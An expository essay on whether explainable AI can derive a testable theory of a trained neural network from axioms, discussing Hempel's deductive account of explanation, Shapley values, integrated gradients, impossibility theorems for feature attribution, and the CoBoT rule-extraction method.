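# Whether explainable AI can give a learned model a theory derived from axioms

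## What a theory of a trained network would have to do

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers from examples, and the finished network can label photographs or continue a text although nobody wrote down how it should do so. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that tries to make the behaviour of such systems understandable to people. Most of its methods describe a network after training. A theory would go further by deriving testable predictions about the network from a short set of stated assumptions. Whether a trained network can have such a theory depends partly on what one expects a theory to do.

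### Networks, training and explainable AI

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. A photograph enters the network as a list of pixel brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum, for instance replacing negative sums with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. With two layers, the calculation is f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ is the nonlinear rule. After training, the weights stay the same for every photograph, while the activations change.

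Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. An image classifier's loss falls as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. Gradient descent is the usual method for reducing the loss. At each step, a computer works out how much the loss L would change if each weight w rose slightly, then moves that weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. The procedure usually starts from random weights and repeats this step many times.

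Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that mathematics and code specify a network and its training completely, whereas a physicist's equations are separate from the physical object they describe. A theory of a network is still difficult because the network has millions if not trillions of parameters (the weights and similar adjustable numbers), arranged in deeply nested nonlinear functions.

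XAI methods try to cut this down to something a person can read. Feature attribution scores each part of an input for its influence on the output, and a saliency map displays these scores as highlighted areas of a photograph. Other methods build a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that reproduces the network's outputs. LIME, a popular method that Boge and Mosig (2025) use as an example in *Put it to the Test*, approximates the network near one input and lists the features that carry most weight in the approximation. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal features and circuits that the network uses to compute its outputs. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, notes that AI research still has no formal definition of "explainability" or "interpretability". Philosophers of science have studied explanation for much longer, and their best-known account is strict.

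### Explanation as deduction from laws

When a mercury thermometer is dipped quickly into hot water, the mercury first drops, then rises. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) uses this example to set out what philosophers now call the deductive-nomological account ("nomological" roughly means lawful). The heat reaches the glass tube first, and the glass expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the column falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands considerably more than glass, so the column rises. The premises of this explanation include particular conditions, such as the thermometer being a glass tube partly full of mercury, and general laws about how glass and mercury respond to heat. Together they entail that the column will drop and then rise.

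Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation of this kind. The fact to be explained must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the deduction must depend on those laws. The premises must also be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and they must be true. But not every true generalisation is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Hempel's example of a school board whose members all happen to be bald. Being on the board does not explain why any member is bald. Philosophers still have not agreed on a criterion that separates laws from accidental generalisations like this one.

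Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in timing, a claim later called the symmetry thesis. Anyone who knew the laws and the conditions in advance could have predicted the drop before the thermometer touched the water. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted that many everyday explanations are therefore incomplete. A driver may say that the car overturned because a tyre blew out, but nobody could have predicted the accident from the blow-out alone.

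The most familiar objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for explanation is the flagpole example, which Valentino and Freitas (2022) set out premise by premise in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*. Given the height h of the pole, the elevation θ of the sun and the laws of light and geometry, one can deduce the length of the shadow, s = h / tan θ. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. But one can also use the same laws to deduce the height from the shadow, h = s tan θ. This deduction satisfies the conditions too, yet no one thinks that the shadow explains the height of the pole. The philosopher Wesley Salmon attributed the difference to causation, since the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

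Salmon also gave an example of a deduction from an irrelevant fact. Men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he will not become pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills do not explain why he does not become pregnant. Valentino and Freitas conclude that predictive power is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. Some philosophers go further and deny that explanation needs laws at all, because "my knee knocked over the inkwell" seems to explain a spill. Hempel answered that anyone who says "knocked" is tacitly appealing to a law. For a trained network, Valentino and Freitas's more modest conclusion is enough. Deducing the network's behaviour is useful, provided that the deduction starts from what produces the behaviour and leaves out what makes no difference to it.

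### Why deduction alone is cheap

A deduction of this kind is always available for a trained network. The premises are the value of every weight, the rules of arithmetic and the pixels of one photograph, and the output follows from them. The flagpole objection does not apply, because the weights and the input produce the output. The deduction also counts as a prediction, because one can carry it out before seeing the result. A computer does so every time someone runs the network.

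This is not a theory, because its premises, which number in the billions for a large network, only restate the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move each atom at will, but who might still be unable to predict what a storm will do next week without simulating all of it. The birth control example also applies, because a deduction that uses every weight may include many that don't affect the output being explained.

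The deduction lacks compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate compression with a pendulum, where an equation and the starting conditions replace a long table of positions and also give positions that nobody has yet recorded. A theory also has to be short in a form that people can use, because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

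Nguyen raises the possibility that networks carry out computations too complex and distributed to be described succinctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the opposite view as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without it. That is a good reason for researchers in the field to proceed as if the conjecture were true, but evidence that it is true has to come from actual networks.

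### Deriving from the weights and deriving from training

A researcher can try to shorten the deduction from either of two starting points. Derivation from the weights means deducing what the finished network does from its weights. Derivation from training means using the architecture, the data and the training rule to deduce what the network will learn, before anyone looks at the weights.

Nguyen cites work in which image classifiers were much more likely to recognise cows against grass than on a beach. Someone might inspect the weights of such a classifier and show that green areas in the lower half of a picture raise the score for "cow". This derivation from the weights would explain the failures on beaches, but not why the weights came to have these values. Someone else might predict the failures in advance by observing that nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass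 and showing that gradient descent strengthens any connection that lowers the loss. This would be a derivation from training, or at least the outline of one.

Hempel and Oppenheim described a similar relation between laws. Galileo's law of falling bodies explains why a particular stone lands when it does, and Newton's laws, with the mass and radius of the earth, explain why Galileo's law holds. A derivation from training explains the trained network in roughly the way Newton's laws explain Galileo's. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, 2026) proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory at this level.

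Anyone with the data, the code and the random starting weights can rerun the training and obtain the same network, up to small numerical differences. This deduces the network from its causes, but the deduction is even longer than the list of weights, and a theory has to provide a shorter one. A theory will often have to leave out the exact starting weights, in which case its conclusions concern what happens on average or with high probability. Hempel's later work allows for such conclusions, since he accepted that statistical laws can explain an event by showing that it was very likely.

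### A theory of the network is not a theory of the world

Scientists often study a network to learn about something else, such as proteins or tumours. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine whether explaining the network also explains the phenomenon. They distinguish the phenomenon f, a trained model h that approximates it, and an explanation g that approximates the model. They call a model reliable when its predictions agree with what happens in the world, and an explanation faithful when it correctly describes the model. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not establish how the phenomenon works. Checking reliability involves comparing only outcomes, and checking faithfulness involves examining only the model, so neither check tests whether the model reaches an outcome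 in the same way the world does.

One example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Boge and Mosig argue that scientists have learned a great deal from its predictions about the shapes of proteins, but little about why proteins fold as they do. A complete account of its internal workings would explain the network rather than protein folding. It might suggest a mechanism of folding, and Boge and Mosig think that XAI can help in this way, but biologists would still have to test the mechanism on proteins. Oh and Jin also accept that a faithful explanation can supply hypotheses about the world, as long as prior theory or new experiments support them.

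The gap matters less to someone studying the network itself. A theory of a learned model can succeed completely even when the model is wrong about the world. A good theory of the cow classifier would predict its mistakes on beaches just as well as its successes in meadows.

### Holmberg's argument that networks contain no theory

Some critics think the project fails at the outset. Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, starts from David Hume's problem of induction, which is that past experience gives no logical guarantee about new cases. Holmberg argues that a scientific explanation therefore needs a theory that permits deduction and that observation could falsify. In older kinds of machine learning, a designer used a theory of the subject to select the algorithm, so the program and the theory overlapped. With a neural network, training forms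 the function from data and labels. Holmberg concludes that a network contains no model based on a falsifiable theory and cannot yield a scientifically valid explanation.

In a small case study that accompanies the argument, ten participants used saliency methods to examine how ResNet50, a standard image classifier, labelled pictures of animals and headgear. The network labelled a horse "great dane", because "horse" was not among its categories. It labelled a pond with three mallards, one male and two female, "drake". The saliency maps could highlight a coloured head or the form of a tail, but they did not show why the label should depend on the drake and not the other ducks. Participants had to supply the reasons from their own knowledge of animals. The study is too small to settle much, as Holmberg more or less concedes, but the argument does not really depend on it.

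Holmberg's argument is weakest in the step from what the network contains to what anyone can explain. A thermometer contains no theory of heat, but Hempel and Oppenheim could explain the movement of its mercury because physicists have a theory of glass and mercury. Scientists routinely have theories of things that contain none, and a network could be one of them. Training works by induction, but that only describes how the weights came about. A claim about what those weights do, or about what gradient descent will produce from given data, can be as precise and falsifiable as a claim about mercury. Holmberg comes close to admitting this in writing that some XAI methods are useful for falsifying a model and can reveal a network's strengths and weaknesses.

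A narrower version of the argument still holds. Holmberg wants systems that can explain why the animal in a picture is an elephant and not a zebra, but a theory of the network would explain only why the network outputs "elephant". Oh and Jin describe this gap. The thermometer reply also shows only that such a theory is possible. Physicists had to find the laws of thermal expansion, and somebody would have to find the corresponding laws for a network. The philosopher Páez doubts that this can happen. According to *What is Interpretability?*, Páez holds that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible and recommends that researchers seek understanding by other means, including simplified models of how a network functions. But a simplified model that correctly predicts new cases would already be close to a theory.

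### Testable explanations, and the kind of science that tests them

Boge and Mosig demand that the explanations themselves be testable. Their main example is scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. The remedy then failed unpredictably for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The identification of vitamin C in 1933 explained the failures. Without that explanation, the navy could not predict when the remedy would stop working, and users of a trained network often cannot predict when it will fail.

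For an explanation to be testable, there must be conditions under which scientists would reject it, and it must be precise enough for them to say what those conditions are. Boge and Mosig do not ask for everything that Hempel and Oppenheim asked for. They follow the philosopher Heather Douglas, for whom an explanation need not itself be a prediction but must make testable predictions available. Nor do they want a single failed test to refute an explanation outright, as the philosopher Karl Popper's account would suggest. They prefer to compare rivals by probability, and borrow a measure of explanatory power from Jonah Schupbach. Leaving background knowledge aside, the power of a hypothesis H to explain evidence E is

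[P(H | E) − P(H | not-E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not-E)],

which runs from −1, where H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, where H perfectly explains E.

In the cow classifier example, let H be the hypothesis that the network relies on grass, and let its only rival be that the network relies on the animal's shape. Suppose that both seem equally likely at first. Let E be the result that the network fails on most pictures of cows on beaches, with a probability of 0.95 if H is true and 0.05 if the rival is true. If E occurs, the probability of H rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If E does not occur, it falls to 0.05. The explanatory power of H is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.9. A saliency map that highlights the lower half of a meadow photograph is much weaker evidence for H, because the cow's legs are also in that half and both hypotheses fit the map.

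Boge and Mosig apply this demand mainly to claims about the world the data came from, but they also warn against "just so stories" about AI systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask whether interpretability is a natural science, like biology, or a formal science, like algebra. Networks are formal objects. Researchers can observe them exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, change any internal value and prove theorems about them. Yet interpretability researchers mostly want to know why a network generalises as it does, and they proceed by conjecture and experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the field is a natural science whose objects are artificial and formal.

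This seems to describe current practice accurately, but anyone who wants a theory need not follow it. A proof about a network's exact weights has to be checked for errors, but it needs no experiment to confirm it. A proof about an idealised network is just as certain mathematically, but its assumptions hold only roughly for the real network, so we have to measure how well its conclusion fits.

### Five tests

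These arguments yield five questions to put to any proposed theory of a trained network.

1. Do the predictions follow from the stated assumptions? Hempel and Oppenheim's first condition applies here, with allowance for predictions that are only probable. The usual way to fall short is to measure the network and insert the result where the deduction had a gap. A number obtained in this way is a fitted quantity. Physicists use them too, but each one marks something that the theory has not derived.

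2. Is the theory shorter than the model? The comparison has to include the fitted quantities and any tables that the theory needs, as well as its headline assumptions. A list of the weights fails this test, and so does a complete rerun of the training.

3. Could the predictions have failed? A prediction made before the measurement is the clearest case. One made afterwards can still count if it is precise and if a plausible rival would have led to a different result.

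4. Does the theory match the internals? Two programs can sort the same list by different methods and give identical answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A constructive empiricist, for whom a theory need only be right about what is observable, might drop this test for a theory of outputs alone.

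5. How far does the theory reach? It may hold for one network on one kind of input, or for every network of a given design, whatever its size and starting weights. Nguyen's standard of comparison is gravity, which is the same on the surface of the earth as in the orbit of the moon, and deep learning has few theories that extend reliably so far from the conditions in which researchers first checked them.

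## Feature attribution: axioms about the explanation

Feature attribution is the branch of explainable AI that relies most explicitly on axioms. An attribution method divides one output of a trained network among the inputs. Suppose a bank's network gives a loan applicant a score of 0.8. The method compares the applicant with a baseline, here a typical applicant who scores 0.5, and divides the difference of 0.3 among income, credit history and the other features. A feature that lowered the score receives a negative share.

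There are many ways to divide the 0.3, and experiments do not easily show which is right. One test is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the network's output falls, but the output may fall only because the altered photographs look unnatural and unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, could think of no experiment that separated this effect from a fault in the network or in the attribution method. They therefore started from conditions that any acceptable division should satisfy. These conditions are axioms about the explanation, and the network appears in them only as the thing to be explained.

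### Shapley values

The best-known conditions come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a sum together should share it, given the amount v(S) that each possible group S would have earned alone. For a network, the players are the features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S keep their actual values. Shapley's axioms are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between v for all the features and v for none.
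- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every group receive equal shares.
- Null player: a feature that makes no difference to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two other games, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Shapley proved that exactly one division satisfies all four. With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

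where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. In words, one restores the features one at a time, records how much the output changes when i arrives, and averages over all possible orders.

The proof starts from the fact that any v is a sum of simple games, one for each group, in which a fixed amount appears only when the whole group is present. In each simple game, the null player axiom gives nothing to players outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency split the amount equally within it. Additivity then lets us add up each player's shares across the games. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) recommends thinking of Shapley values this way, as an equal split of every joint effect among the features that produce it.

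The theorem takes v as given, but a network always needs a value for every input, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. SHAP, a method that applies Shapley values to machine learning, has several versions for this reason. Enouen and Liu describe three substitutes: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the data without regard to the other features, and values that normally accompany the remaining features. The attributions satisfy the axioms with respect to whichever v results, but not necessarily with respect to the network. Suppose that a network's output is x₁, and that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. With the third substitute, either feature alone is enough to recover the output, so each receives half the credit, even though the network doesn't use x₂.

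### Integrated gradients

The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, can miss a feature's influence. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Their sensitivity axiom excludes this result by requiring that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score.

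Their own method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to Shapley's efficiency axiom. The method also satisfies versions of Shapley's other three axioms.

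Another of its axioms, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input. This is reasonable if the aim is to share out credit. But attributions that satisfy the axiom cannot show which of two procedures a network uses to reach its output, so they cannot pass the fourth of the five tests, which is whether a theory matches the network's internals.

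Sundararajan and colleagues argued for uniqueness in two steps. Any path from the baseline to the input gives a method of this kind, called a path method, and they claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the null player condition. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric features equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to both claims, and they repair both. The first repair adds the axiom that no feature may receive a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the only methods that then satisfy the axioms are path methods whose paths never double back, and weighted averages of those methods. The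 second repair requires that the scores stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among single paths that never double back, only the straight line satisfies both this requirement and symmetry.

Shapley values also belong to the larger family, because they average over all the paths that change one feature at a time. So two methods, each unique under its own axioms, can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller along the whole straight line from baseline to input, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. They call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that integrated gradients splits the credit 100 to 1 and the Shapley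 value splits it equally. They doubt that there is a single best method. A uniqueness theorem proves that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms, but the user still has to choose the list.

### Two functions with the same attribution

Even when the two methods agree, their scores can fail to determine how the function behaves. An example is the pair f = x₁x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1).

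| | f = x₁x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradient of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output after setting x₁ to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value of x₁ in f averages its contribution over two orders. If x₁ arrives first it adds 0, because x₂ is still 0, and if it arrives second it adds 1. For integrated gradients, the gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 1/2. In g, x₁ adds 1/2 in either order, and its gradient is 1/2 everywhere. Both methods therefore give x₁ a score of 1/2 in both functions, although removing x₁ would lower the output by 1/2 in g and by 1 in f.

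A score of zero can also mislead. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and both methods give each input a score of zero. Yet changing x₁ from 1 to 0 at (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

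This can happen because there are more unknowns than equations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the SHAP values of d features give d equations for 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages of the function. With ten features, that is ten equations for 1,023 unknowns.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. They imagine a user who wants to know what a network does when one feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution alone. Call the first hypothesis the null. Specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the other is true, each taken for the least favourable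 network. For every method that is complete and linear, and every way of reading its scores, the main theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 for each, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing. "Linear" here means only that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear in this sense.

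The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously over a range around its current value, and that part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second requirement.

The proof can be illustrated with a single feature, x. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Let p(x) = x, and let q(x) equal 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so both give x a score of 1. But increasing x to 1.1 raises p to 1.1 and lowers q to 0.9. One could also give x any other score by changing q only near the baseline, leaving its behavior near the input the same. Linearity extends the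 construction to many features, because one can choose a model in which the other features contribute nothing.

A positive score for income does not imply that the applicant should earn more. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient is reliable for one narrow task, detecting whether a sufficiently small change in a feature matters. Complete and linear methods can fail even at this task, because their scores also depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

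The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might produce only networks that avoid it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average over the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the sign of the attribution disagrees with that of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. That range is correct for baselines that average zero, but with n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, which also meets their stated conditions, the signs disagree only about 2 per cent of the time.

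Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone age) and three sets of small images. For 20 test examples per network, they moved individual features by up to 10 per cent of their range in each direction and recorded the output. They then tested how well the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On some of the tables, LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better.

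On images, no method did much better than guessing. This evidence is weaker than the results for tabular data because the features were single pixels. A small change to one pixel may hardly affect the output, and people read a saliency map by regions.

### The defence that attributions answer a narrower question

Enouen and Liu think such tests misunderstand SHAP. They compare a SHAP value to a height and a gradient to a slope, and consider it a mistake to test one as if it were the other. On their view, a score of 1/2 is x₁'s correct share of the rise from the baseline, for both f and g, and is not meant to predict what happens when x₁ changes. This defence of the arithmetic is sound and consistent with the impossibility theorems. But accepting it means giving up the uses that made attribution attractive, such as advising the loan applicant.

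Günther and colleagues consider a similar defence, that a local explanation should concern only the decision at hand. They answer that every practical method also examines the function at other points, so its explanation ought to rule out some of the functions that would give the same output. They call an explanation informative if the set of functions that remains is less able to fit random labels than the original set. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but can be informative about trees of limited depth. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the function's slopes are known to be limited and to change slowly, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold nearby too. The general result for gradients extends the negative results to a method that Bilodeau and colleagues had found reliable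 for very small changes. But any reduction in the ability to fit random labels meets the standard, however slight, so a method that passes may still be of little use.

Limiting the class of models is the more promising solution. If the network is known to be linear, the user can recover its coefficients from its attributions. Enouen and Liu prove more generally that their version of SHAP can settle every hypothesis about a class of models exactly when the models contain no interactions between features. They assume the user has the scores for every input, which trace out a whole curve for each feature. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the example of p and q, which have only one feature and so no interactions. The curves for p and q are easy to tell apart, but a score at one point doesn't give the user the whole curve. The same assumption separates their result from that of Günther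 and colleagues, who find SHAP uninformative for sums of single-feature functions if those functions are arbitrarily deep trees.

Enouen and Liu also propose checking SHAP by training an additive model, which is a sum of one-feature curves, on the same data as the network. If the additive model is as accurate as the network, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that data. If it is less accurate, SHAP is probably obscuring interactions. On photographs of birds, the additive model was less accurate by a wide margin. Passing the check does not prove that SHAP is trustworthy when features are correlated, because their theorems show that an additive model can then fit functions that still contain interactions in their statistical sense.

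Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct remedy of choosing a concrete question and querying the model. A user can test whether a feature matters by trying n random values of it and checking whether the output changes. If the output changes by at most L times the change in the feature, this test never flags an irrelevant feature, and it detects an effect of size ε within a range δ with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. For L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries detect the effect with a probability of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features tested together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. The answers are reliable, but they are measurements of the network, and each new question requires new measurements.

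Other recent work changes the axioms or adds limits. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds attributions up from functions so simple that their explanation seems certain. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, because its scores matter only relative to one another and adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore does not cover the method, but this is not evidence that its scores predict behaviour. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, different models can rank them differently, and no single ranking can be faithful to all the models. Averaging over many models gives a stable ranking, but it describes the group rather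 than any one network.

### Axioms about the method and assumptions about the model

Integrated gradients and Shapley values follow from their axioms once the user has chosen a baseline or a way of removing features. But these axioms apply to every network. If the scores for a network didn't add up to the total the axioms require, that would point to a bug in the code or an error in the approximation and reveal nothing about the network. A method can therefore be derived from axioms without being a theory of the model, because the axioms don't rule out any behaviour by the model.

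Unlike an axiom about the explanation, an assumption about the model can be false. Suppose someone claims that a function F of two features has no interactions, meaning that it is a sum of one-feature functions. Then F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0) must be zero, so four queries can refute the claim. If the claim is true, each feature's score equals the amount by which the output falls when that feature returns to its baseline value, so the scores can be used to predict those falls. The predicted fall of 1/2 is correct for g, where the four-term sum is 0, but wrong for f, where the sum is 1.

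## A rule-based theory of a classifier's observed behaviour

Claims about a model can be false, so together they might form a theory. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI* (2025), Müller, Toborek and colleagues tried to build such a theory for small classifiers. It consists of rules such as "if income is between 5 and 6 and debt is between 3 and 5, the network approves the loan". A program called CoBoT (Constructive Box Theorizer) forms the rules from the network's answers and revises them when a new answer contradicts one.

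Together the rules are a surrogate for the network. A well-known weakness of surrogates is that several can match a network equally well and still rely on different features. If income and savings rise and fall together in a bank's records, one surrogate could use income, another could use savings, and both could reproduce every decision. Müller and colleagues therefore want internal fidelity, or agreement with how the network reaches its outputs, as well as agreement with the outputs. Scientists face the same difficulty when two theories make the same predictions about everything observable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks science can succeed without deciding between such theories, and Müller and colleagues take their standard for a theory from him.

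### Constructive empiricism

A scientific realist holds that physics aims at a true account of electrons as well as of instrument readings. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, set out in *The Scientific Image* in 1980, holds that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they state about observable things is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, accepting a theory involves believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to using it for new phenomena. Scientists also prefer theories that are simple, elegant or explanatory, but van Fraassen counts these qualities as pragmatic virtues, which make a theory more useful but no more likely to be true. For instance, Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides, although physicists no longer think it is true.

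Müller and colleagues turn this into three requirements for a theory of a network. It must agree with every observation collected so far, predict the network's output on unseen inputs well enough to satisfy its users, and be in a form that a program can revise. They also treat short rules as a pragmatic virtue. The group later rearranged the requirements as three obligations: agreement with every observation, a commitment to revise, and auditability, which means documenting the assumptions and revisions well enough for an outsider to check them. Success on unseen inputs is no longer an obligation. The group calls all of this, together with the stored observations, a "scientific theory of a black box".

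Van Fraassen's standard, empirical adequacy, requires more than agreement with every observation so far. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an empirically adequate theory has to be right about all actual observable phenomena, including those that nobody ever observes. Some critics think an empiricist should not believe so much on limited evidence. Monton and van Fraassen answer that if science aimed only at truth about what people had already observed, nobody would have a scientific reason to run an experiment that produces something new. A theory of a network also needs to cover cases nobody has observed, since a bank mostly wants to know what its network will do with the next applicant.

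### How CoBoT builds its boxes

Each of CoBoT's rules is a box, which consists of a label and a range for each of a few features. With two features, the box is a rectangle on a graph. CoBoT treats each new input as follows.

1. It queries the network and stores the input with the label that the network gives.
2. It runs a local explainer, which is an attribution method such as LIME or integrated gradients, to score the features for this one output. It keeps the features with the highest positive scores, up to a limit k that the user sets.
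3. It looks up the boxes that it has already built for exactly this set of features. If there are none, it starts a new collection with a box that contains only the new input.
4. If the input falls inside a box with the right label, CoBoT changes nothing.
5. If the input falls outside every box in the collection, CoBoT gives it a box of its own and tries to merge this box with others.
6. If the input falls inside a box with the wrong label, CoBoT dissolves that box, gives every stored input in it a separate box, and then merges again.

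CoBoT merges the two closest boxes with the same label by replacing them with the smallest box that contains both. If the new box overlaps any other box in the collection, CoBoT undoes the merger. It continues until no further merger is possible. The boxes never extend beyond values that CoBoT has observed.

Other programs extract rules from networks, but Müller and colleagues argue that two of the better-known ones do not produce a theory. Anchors searches for a rule around a single input, and its rules can be long and can extend to infinity in some directions. CFIRE produces rules for the whole network, but rules with different labels can overlap, and an update may still leave a new observation unexplained.

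### One contradiction on two features

Suppose a bank's network scores income and debt from 0 to 10, and the local explainer always selects these two features. The network has approved four applicants, whose (income, debt) scores are (1, 1), (2, 2), (5, 3) and (6, 5). CoBoT has merged them into one "approve" box, with incomes from 1 to 6 and debts from 1 to 5. The network then refuses an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 4, who falls inside this box.

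CoBoT dissolves the box into four single points and adds a fifth for the refused applicant. The closest pair of approved applicants is (1, 1) and (2, 2), at a distance of about 1.4, so CoBoT joins them. Next it joins (5, 3) and (6, 5), at a distance of about 2.2. If it joined the two resulting boxes, it would get the original box back, with the refused applicant inside, so it undoes that merger. There are now three boxes:

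| Label | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Approve | 5 to 6 | 3 to 5 |
| Refuse | 2 | 4 |

These boxes agree with all five decisions, but none covers an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, for whom the old box predicted approval. If the network approves everyone whose income is at least as high as their debt, CoBoT has lost a correct prediction by correcting a mistake elsewhere. Once the network approves such an applicant, CoBoT can widen the second box to incomes from 4 to 6.

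More applicants near the line where income equals debt would force CoBoT to add boxes, because rectangles can follow a sloping line only in steps. The rule "approve if income is at least as high as debt" would cover every case, but a finite set of boxes can't express it.

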